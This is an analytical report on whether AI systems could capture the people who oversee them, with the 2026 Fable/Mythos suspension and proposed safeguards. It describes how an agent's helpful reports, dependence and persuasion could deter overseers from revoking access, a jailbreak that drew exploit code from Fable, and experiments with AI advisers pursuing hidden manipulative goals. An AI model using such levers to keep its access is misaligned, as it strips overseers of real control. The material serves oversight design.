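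Researchers have found evidence that the prospect of a private-sector job can make officials either tougher or more lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of lawyers who brought accounting cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their results suggested that, overall, the prospect of a job at a private law firm made the lawyers more aggressive, though there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

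The difference may come from what each employer wants. A law firm that defends companies against the regulator wants someone who knows how to win such cases, and a tough record shows that she does. A firm that wants patents gains directly from a friendly examiner. If that is right, whether officials can move to industry matters less than what sort of official the industry wants to hire.

### When to call it capture

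Carpenter and Moss think that people see capture far too readily. They compare the usual evidence to neighbours' testimony that a murder victim argued with his son a few days before his death. The testimony makes the son a reasonable suspect, but no court should convict him on that alone. In one example, an economist noticed that large textile firms had stopped pressing for changes to cotton dust rules once they complied with them. The economist inferred that the firms valued the rules as a barrier to new competitors, but inertia or broad public support could also explain why they stopped.

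They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore:

- say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

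Few cases pass the test for regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest in the United States, but they question whether the evidence shows capture even there.

Carpenter and Moss also object that Stigler's followers often went straight from finding capture to recommending deregulation. They argue that capture is a matter of degree. Suppose an honest inspector would prevent £100,000 of harm a year, and one who has grown too friendly with the firms prevents £60,000. If each costs £20,000 to employ, the friendly inspector is still worth having. They call this weak capture. Strong capture is bad enough that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and a new policy.

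Requiring proof of intent excludes much of what Kwak describes. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but think the opposite error is more common. Their standard seems right for a historian or a prosecutor, who has to decide whether to blame someone. The plumber mainly needs to know whether she can rely on her consultant's report. If he has stopped noticing faults because he likes the seller's staff, the faulty agent stays in use whether or not the staff meant to win him over.

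### What an AI system has to offer

An AI system usually has no money of its own and no jobs to give, so it cannot influence its overseers through the revolving door. An agent with a company card could in principle buy its overseer a present, but the payment would appear on the owner's bank statement. The companies that make AI systems can influence governments as other companies do, by offering jobs, contracts and political donations.

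Stigler's argument also applies mainly to makers and users. It doesn't fit the plumber, because she pays for every duplicate invoice herself and so has good reason to care. It fits better when the harm falls on strangers. If a company's agent sends a million unwanted sales e-mails, each recipient loses a few seconds and none of them will organise against it. The organised group on the other side is the company and its supplier, not the agent, which has no vote and doesn't lobby.

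Usefulness is the nearest thing an AI system has to Tirole's hidden favours. Suppose the plumber's consultant also uses her agent to draft his monthly reports, which saves him £80 worth of work each time. If he reports a fault and she cancels the agent, he loses £960 over the next year, so the £80 she offers for evidence is no longer nearly enough to make reporting worthwhile. Although nobody has offered him a bargain, the help works like a favour that depends on his silence, and none of its value is lost in the transfer. If monitoring the agent is his only work for her, cancelling it also costs him his whole fee.

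An AI agent can also make its overseer's job easy, as the foreman's workers did, by answering every question immediately and never complaining about an inspection. This may just be good service, but an overseer who has grown used to it would lose it by revoking the agent's access.

Information capture is the form that best applies to AI systems. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. If the agent supplies all the plumber's evidence, she keeps the formal authority to cancel its card but loses much of the real authority. Wagner's version relies on a legal duty to consider everything that comes in, which the plumber doesn't have, so she can leave a long report unread. A safety reviewer who must clear every alarm is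 in much the same position as an American agency, and an AI system can write explanations faster than any lobbyist.

Of Kwak's three routes, status looks the most relevant. If a model writes excellent code, people might listen to it on whether it is safe, much as people listened to the turtle hunters on politics. Skill at coding is some evidence that the model knows about software, but it isn't evidence that the model reports its own faults. Relationships work through concern about what the other party thinks, so they probably matter less for most office software, though an overseer who is emotionally attached to a system might feel that concern. Shared identity seems weakest, because few people would count an AI purchasing agent as one of their own group. But Kwak's idea of identity also includes how officials see their own role. A manager who has become known as her firm's champion of AI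 may find it hard to switch it off.

Bernstein's ageing process also fits this case quite well. The plumber may check fewer invoices as months pass without apparent problems. Some of that decline is sensible, since a year without apparent problems is evidence that the agent works. But the year would look the same if she had merely stopped noticing errors.

### Testing for it

An overseer who becomes more lenient may have been captured or learned that the system is reliable. It is hard to tell which from records of past decisions, because the system, the overseer and the kinds of fault all change over time. An experiment based on Carpenter and Moss's three requirements might distinguish the two.

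A large company in which 160 managers each oversee a copy of the same purchasing agent could test whether the agent's own weekly summaries make managers less likely to suspend it. The company would first write a rule that managers should suspend the agent after any overpayment that nobody can explain. It would then plant an identical overpayment in every manager's accounts. Half of the managers, chosen at random, would see both the summaries and the bank records, and the rest would see only the bank records. If 80% of managers with only the records suspend the agent, but only 60% of those who also see its summaries do, the summaries are probably the reason. With 80 managers in each group, a true difference of this size would reach statistical significance about four times in five.

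One round would show influence but not a steady shift. To detect a shift, the company would have to plant a similar error a year later and see whether the gap had grown. Because the second error would be no less serious than the first, a manager could not justify ignoring it by pointing to improvements in the agent.

Intent is harder to establish. If the seller had chosen its summary style based on how many customers cancelled, its records might prove it, and the seller would be responsible. To test the AI system itself, the company could compare how fully the system reports its own errors with how fully it reports the same errors made by a different system. A consistent difference would show that the system treats its own errors more leniently, but not why, since training alone could produce that habit.

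If the gap between the managers grew but neither comparison showed any sign of intent, the result would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The company would still have good reason to stop relying on managers who read the summaries. The plumber can't run this experiment because she is one person with perhaps three duplicate payments a year. Her seller has thousands of customers and could run it easily, but would have little reason to publish a result showing that its summaries kept faulty agents in use.

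## Company leaders and governments as holders of the power to revoke

Company leaders and government officials have the widest power to revoke an AI system's access, but the evidence about them comes from a handful of cases, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the outcome. A company can show 160 managers the same planted error and compare what they do, but nobody can run that test on a chief executive or a commerce secretary, because there is only one of each and they rarely face the same decision twice.

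### What a developer's leaders stand to lose

A developer that withdraws a leading model loses revenue, and its owners may lose much more. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, shortly before it filed to go public. It listed on 19 November and finished its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). At that value, a withdrawal that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders about $17.5 billion. Executives who own shares would bear some of that loss.

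Protecting the share price can also be a reason for caution. A disaster traced to a model would lower the price far more than withdrawing the model would, and Bove thinks the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models could have hindered the listing. But shareholders have much less reason to worry about harm to strangers that has no consequences for the company.

Competition adds another reason to leave a model on. If a rival's model would do the same damage anyway, withdrawing one's own prevents less of it. Let b be the share of the harm that the developer itself would bear, and s the share that would happen anyway through other models. The earlier threshold, r = C/H, then becomes

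r = C / [b(1 − s)H].

Suppose withdrawal costs 10 and the harm is 100. A developer that counted all the harm and had no rivals would withdraw once the probability of harm reached 10%. If half the harm would happen even after withdrawal, the threshold rises to 20%. If the developer also bears only a quarter of the remaining harm, it rises to 80%.

The two adjustments are not equally defensible. Ignoring harm to strangers reflects a plain conflict of interest. The point about rivals, if true, would matter even to a completely unselfish leader. But every developer can make the same point about the others, with the result that none of them withdraws. A government can avoid this by acting on all of them at once.

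### The OpenAI board in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and was supposed to be independent. It owed its duty to humanity, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat on it. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that he would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

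Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman. It noticed, judged, decided and acted, but it could not keep to its decision without losing almost all of the company's staff. The employees had money at stake, since a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion would have let them sell their shares. They may also have been loyal, or unconvinced by a board that told them very little, and the record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

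There is little evidence that Altman's dismissal was a fight between safety and profit, though people often describe it that way. OpenAI's *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI* (2024) summarises a law firm's inquiry, which found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The inquiry also found that the board had not expected to destabilise the company. These findings aren't conclusive, because OpenAI commissioned the inquiry and published only a summary. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the board was badly placed to notice a dangerous model.

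No AI system played a part in the reversal. A board that tried to withdraw a profitable model would face much the same pressure from staff and investors, though it might do better if it could show them clear evidence of danger.

### How the US government withdrew two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, with the jailbreak, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

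Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing. It called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies had called by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to get Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a national security threat without giving details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

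The letter, which News Times (2026) quotes, required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model to any foreign person "wherever located", including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when chief executive Dario Amodei realised the letter meant taking the models offline, he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

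The whole process took about a day, which shows how fast a government can act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. The legal basis was doubtful, because using a model remotely may not count as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

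### What each side said

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, he said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. In his view, the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic replied on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and ones other public models could find. It later reported that every model it had tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit. In terms of the formula above, Anthropic was arguing that s was close to 1 and that withdrawing Fable therefore prevented almost nothing.

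An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar that Mythos had set. The two positions may be compatible, since Amazon's technique could have exposed nothing special while officials worried about what a better technique would get out of the same underlying model. If that was their reasoning, it would have been better to include it in the letter, which by Anthropic's account gave no specific details of the concern.

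### Who argued for restoration

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) explains that the signatories were worried because people who defend computer systems routinely find flaws and show how to exploit them. Developers who feared punishment might remove those abilities from their AI systems, while Chinese developers probably would not.

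Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. People who use a tool every day have a reason to want it back. In this case they were also the people best able to judge whether the danger was real, so their expertise was hard to separate from their interest in regaining access.

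A technology industry source told Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could switch it off. The government, which was promoting AI exports, felt this pressure too. Rozenshtein thought it wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the industry. President Trump had already delayed an executive order on AI because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

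The pressure came from the developer of Fable and Mythos, its customers and other people in the industry. None of these accounts describes either system trying to influence anybody.

### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, had informed Anthropic that the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier works against Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

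On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). More than 100 American companies and agencies regained access. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The models became available again on new terms. Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the testing. In his final letter, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

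### How users coped

Software developers, at least, seem to have coped easily with the 19-day suspension. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 people who had used Fable for public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. While Fable was available, 82.3% of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) listed it as the model used. During the suspension, 0.9% listed Fable and 74.6% listed Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that had stayed online.

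Hua compared the former Fable users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Access to Fable raised the share of changes that projects accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 4.3. The former Fable users also didn't slow down during the suspension, when they opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before the release.

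The acceptance rate is a blunt measure. Projects were already accepting about 93% of these developers' changes, which left little room for a better model to raise it. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had approved 95% of the merged ones as their own authors. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of quality, and a developer could have struggled more to get the same result.

The timing also helped. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* points out that the immediate damage was limited because Fable had been live for only three days. Nobody had laid off staff or forgotten how to do the work. The cost of withdrawal, C, was probably about as low as it will ever be for a leading model. C would be much higher for a similar order against every Claude model after companies had built on them for two years.

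After access returned, only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named Fable. This may mean the group hadn't missed it much. But Anthropic had also capped Fable's use under most subscriptions and planned to charge extra for it after 7 July, which could explain much of the drop.

### Whether the restoration was capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture requires more than an industry getting what it wanted, and the restoration falls short of it.

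Anthropic worked hard to get its models back, but it isn't clear that lifting the controls went against the public interest. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, the order was a mistake and lifting it corrected that mistake. If it was serious, the government got a fix for that technique before it let Fable back. The final terms were also stricter for Anthropic than those of 9 June. Government testers examined the safeguards, so officials were not relying wholly on the company for evidence. However, the public knows of the rejected first attempt only through an unnamed official.

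One could just as easily suspect that capture produced the original order. Stigler's theory predicts that companies will use regulators against competitors, and at least six companies called officials before the order went out. But Amazon, one of the callers, stood to lose as an investor, and the reports don't name the others or their motives, so the evidence is too thin for a finding of capture here either.

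Another possible motive for the June order is a grudge. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let them be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. A hostile revoker's decisions follow the evidence no better than a captured one's, though her greater willingness to act may look like independence. She will withdraw safe systems as well as dangerous ones.

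### Approval as something to trade

The executive order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the government in effect imposed it on one company, and other companies noticed. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July it was cleared for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Sources told CNBC that officials were choosing which companies got early access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House gives approvals.

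The administration reportedly finished its framework for testing new models in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

Secrecy matters here because officials can bargain with their power to approve. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of this administration, describes a hypothetical in which officials give one political party's committee early access to a new model and refuse it to the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened. But without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether officials refused approval for safety reasons or as a favour to someone, or whether they granted it on the merits or in return for a favour.

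### AI companies' influence on policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers treat as the problem. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its management of information. They mostly feared that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none. These are informed opinions, and the study did not measure whether any policy had changed.

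OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, as MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI has upped its lobbying efforts nearly sevenfold* (2025). The industry's campaign funding is much larger and supports both sides of the debate over regulation, though not equally. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that wants more safeguards.

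Companies also draft legislation. Days before the June order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that government should be able to block models that outside assessment finds to "present unacceptable risks". In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That standard is much harder to meet than the one in Amodei's essay. There are honest reasons to want a harder standard after Anthropic's experience that summer, but it would also protect Anthropic's revenue.

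Still, the administration has not simply done what the AI industry wants. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, did much to design its AI policy, but Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that influence was moving to Lutnick and others. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry shaken after it had counted heavily on a hands-off president. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. A grudge against Anthropic can't easily explain an inquiry that also covers other companies.

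The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is weaker evidence because its commitments are voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

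### Giving up the power from conviction

Everyone discussed so far has at least claimed to want the power to revoke an AI system's access. But on 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

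Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Altman both spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story. Wang and Altman may be right, but they also had commercial reasons to distance themselves from Anthropic, since they run competing businesses and Anthropic had listed its shares six days earlier.

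There is a reasonable case for handing decisions to an AI system. Human officials make mistakes, hold grudges and take bribes, and a better decision-maker would spare people some of the consequences. The off-switch game also allows for cases where a machine should not defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car should not let a toddler turn it off. But this argument only supports letting an AI system decide, and giving up the power to take those decisions back needs a separate argument.

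Suppose a government department would save £10 million on average by letting an AI system decide its cases, because the system makes fewer mistakes, but there is a 5% chance that the system's aims are wrong in a way nobody has noticed, which would cost £500 million. If the department can't take back control of the decisions, the expected loss of £25 million outweighs the saving. If it can, and would catch the problem in time nine times out of ten, the expected loss falls to £2.5 million and the handover is worth making. On these figures, a permanent handover would be justified only if the chance of wrong aims were below 2%, or if people were so likely to misuse the power to revoke that keeping it did more harm than good.

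Somebody who believes either of those things might give up the power even if no system has flattered, frightened or misled her. Better evidence and a more independent auditor would not necessarily stop her, since she may have weighed the evidence carefully and still reached that conclusion. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks also doesn't fully settle where she should stop handing decisions to a system. Deciding one benefits claim is a task, but a system does a fair amount of governing if it decides every claim in a department where nobody remembers how to.

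## Arrangements that keep the power to revoke independent

Persuasion, attachment or dependence keeps people from revoking an AI system's access more often than principle does. Organisations have long tried to protect inspectors and auditors from similar pressures, with mixed success. Researchers have tested hardly any of these protections on AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from factories and nuclear plants.

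### Triggers fixed in advance

Before anything goes wrong, the plumber could write down that she will freeze the agent's card after a second unexplained double payment. This mainly guards against persuasion and attachment, which work best on people who are still deciding. The pleading-robot experiments give some indirect support, since everyone who was clearly told to switch the robot off did so.

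A fixed trigger applies regardless of circumstances. If the second double payment was the bank's mistake, the plumber loses a good agent until she has sorted it out. Freezing a card is less disruptive than cancelling it, so a trigger that only suspends access can be more sensitive.

Triggers work badly when the overseen party influences the measurement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must hire the auditors who measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent ones from the same plants. True emissions were typically higher than the auditors reported, and many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. The plumber should therefore count double payments from her bank statement, not from the agent's summary.

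She could also change the trigger after the second double payment, deciding that she really meant the third. Requiring her brother, who owns half the firm, to sign any change that makes the rule less strict would give her time to think, though he would probably rely on her account of what had happened.

### Access that ends unless someone renews it

An expiry date on an agent's payment card stops its spending when the owner puts off deciding whether to cancel. Suppose 100 owners are worried about their agents. Twenty decide to cancel, 50 decide to keep the agent, and 30 never decide. With ordinary cards, 80 agents keep spending, compared with 50 if the cards expire. That gain disappears if the 30 undecided owners renew out of habit.

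Having access expire helps more when renewal requires evidence. If an owner would keep her agent anyway, the seller does best to tell her nothing. But the seller can't keep the agent in place by staying silent if she may renew its access only after a complete check.

Renewals take work, and a lapse at the wrong moment can do more damage than the fault that expiry guards against. Both problems create pressure for longer terms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, used to certify reactor designs for 15 years. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Design Certifications Get a 25-Year Shelf-Life Extension* (2025) describes a rule that raised this to 40 years for new and existing certificates, and made planning easier and cheaper for companies. Forty years may be reasonable for a reactor design, which changes slowly, but even 12 months is long for an AI agent whose underlying model the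 seller replaces several times a year.

Governments can also put the expiry date on the safeguard. LexBlog reports that the NRC has added a conditional expiry date to its rule on assessing aircraft impacts at nuclear plants. If an AI safety rule had such a date, the developer would again benefit from delay.

### Evidence gathered without the system's help

In theory, even a mediocre independent check, such as the bookkeeper's audit, protects a revoker from a seller who designs the evidence. In practice, the checker needs a source that the agent doesn't control. For example, the checker could ring two suppliers a month and ask what they charged.

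The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. It also stations them at certain fuel plants, where its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year on weekends, on holidays or late at night. Inspectors must avoid a predictable pattern so the plant can't prepare for them. Someone overseeing an AI agent that handles invoices could likewise check a random selection of them on unpredictable days.

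Inspection is expensive and easy to cut when nothing has gone wrong. NRC staff estimated that a set of changes to reactor oversight would reduce direct inspection hours by 38%. They based their recommendations on more than 25 years of experience, so some of those hours may well have been unnecessary. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the Commission approved key revisions to the inspection programme but still expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor. Fewer inspections also produce fewer findings, which can look like a reason to cut inspections further.

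### Auditors whom the overseen party does not choose

Gujarat's audit system had several safeguards, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. The average reported fee was about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit would have cost at most of the plants, so some auditors presumably had not taken all the readings they reported.

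Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half for four changes:

- the plant had to use an auditor assigned at random;
- the auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements;
- a technical agency repeated 20% of the readings without warning;
- from the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

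Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The changes cut false reports by 80%. Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their terms of employment mattered more than their characters.

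The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. Separate, weaker evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The result also depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters, since plants have little reason to fear an honest report that nobody acts on. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* records that Gujarat introduced random assignment in 2015.

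Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. If they choose and pay the auditors themselves, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system. They could instead pay into a fund that assigns the auditors. The fees would probably be higher, and few firms are competent to audit a leading model, so random assignment might not offer much variety. Repeating an audit is also harder, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is safe enough, whereas a second team can measure a chimney's emissions again and get a comparable number.

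### Rotating the overseers

Rotation is meant to limit the sympathy that builds up when an inspector sees the same people every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has struggled with rotation for more than 40 years. In 1983 it planned to move resident inspectors at least every five years, but had not yet required anyone to go. GAO, Congress's audit office, explained why in *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983). A move would cost each inspector an average of about $7,700 out of pocket, and the NRC feared that many would resign. GAO recommended encouraging moves without requiring them.

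The five-year limit took effect. NRC staff (1997) wrote that it "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, while they were preparing to try a seven-year limit. By December 2022 the limit was seven years, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), which also discouraged inspectors from attending social events with plant employees. In June 2025, Commissioner Hanson voted for a ten-year limit because having to move every seven years made the posts hard to fill (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The Commission approved the change that September (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The fuel-plant manual has had the ten-year limit since 29 June 2026. It also instructs inspectors to spend at least one week a year at another site "to enhance objectivity".

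The limit has doubled, and the latest increase was meant to solve a staffing problem. The staff's 1997 remark is an impression, and good evidence that rotation makes these inspectors more objective is hard to find. The NRC does rate itself on "objectivity through diverse experience", but objectivity is harder to measure than diverse experience. The agency scored red for 2025 and blamed that year's government shutdown.

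Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because each new auditor also needed the factory's business. Rotating the person who oversees an AI agent would weaken attachment and habit, but the successor would read the same summaries. New inspectors at the fuel plants typically overlap with the old ones for about three months, so they may learn some of their predecessors' assumptions. Rotation also loses knowledge, such as which of an agent's explanations have proved wrong.

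A twelve-person plumbing firm has nobody to rotate, but it could more easily copy the week at another site. The owner could spend a few days a year with a rival's agent, which would remind her that other agents exist and show her how they report errors.

### Deciders who never converse with the system

A firm can give the decision to revoke access to somebody who never talks to the system, unlike the gatekeeper in the AI-box game, who had to keep talking to it. The plumber's accountant, for example, could see only the bank records and have the right to freeze the card. He would hear no flattery from the agent and have little chance to grow fond of it.

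This should also weaken persuasion, since AI persuaders seem to get their advantage from long messages full of claims, and lose it when they have to write at human length and speed. But someone who reads the full conversation before deciding still reads all the claims. The accountant therefore needs the underlying records, and perhaps a short list of disputed facts, but not the agent's case for itself.

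Keeping secret the identity of the person who can revoke access might stop the system from tailoring its arguments to that person, though tailoring may not make them much more persuasive. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave a manipulative AI its targets' personality scores and some information about what they knew. They found no clear benefit to the AI, but the study was small enough to have missed one.

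The accountant's isolation limits what he knows. If the agent has a good explanation for the double payment, he may never hear it. The agent can also influence him indirectly, through a plumber or a fitter who has heard its argument and repeats it. A waiting period has limits too. In earlier experiments, persuasion took months to fade noticeably, so waiting overnight mostly gives people time to check facts. The card should stay frozen while they do, because otherwise the delay favours the agent.

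### A second model that warns the user

Most people who can revoke an AI system's access will keep talking to the system because the conversations are useful. To protect people during such conversations, Wachowiak and colleagues tested a "warden", a second AI model that reads the conversation and privately warns the person when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block or change anything.

In the experiment, 120 people each discussed four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files to share with a coding assistant, what strategy to present to a board, and where to invest. The adviser had a hidden goal in two of the four. People chose the option that served that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some would have made those choices anyway, so the difference between the figures is more informative than either alone. The warden had the largest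 effect on investment decisions, where the rate fell by 45 percentage points. The 19-point fall in hiring decisions could have been chance.

The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the people. Manipulative advisers succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. The simulated people did not predict real people's behavior well, but if the pattern holds, a small firm would not need the best available model to watch its agent.

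Warnings also discouraged people from taking good advice. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden took its advice 8.6 points less often. In hiring, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates as steering. Some of this caution was harmless. For instance, when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people with a warden tended to offer particular files instead.

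Half the advisers in the experiment were manipulative, which is surely far more than in ordinary use. Let f be the share that are. In every 100 conversations, a warden prevents about 35f bad decisions and causes 8.6(1 − f) people to reject honest advice. If f is below about 20%, the warden causes more errors than it prevents. It may still be worthwhile, because a bad decision can do much more harm than rejecting honest advice. If it does ten times as much harm, the warden is worthwhile once f exceeds about 2.4%.

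### Who oversees the warden

Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average. They would probably also have trusted a bad warden to some extent, so it matters who supplies the warden. A seller that provided both the agent and the warden would have a reason to keep the warden quiet. Even without that motive, two models from the same developer may miss the same things, and in the experiment with people both models came from Google.

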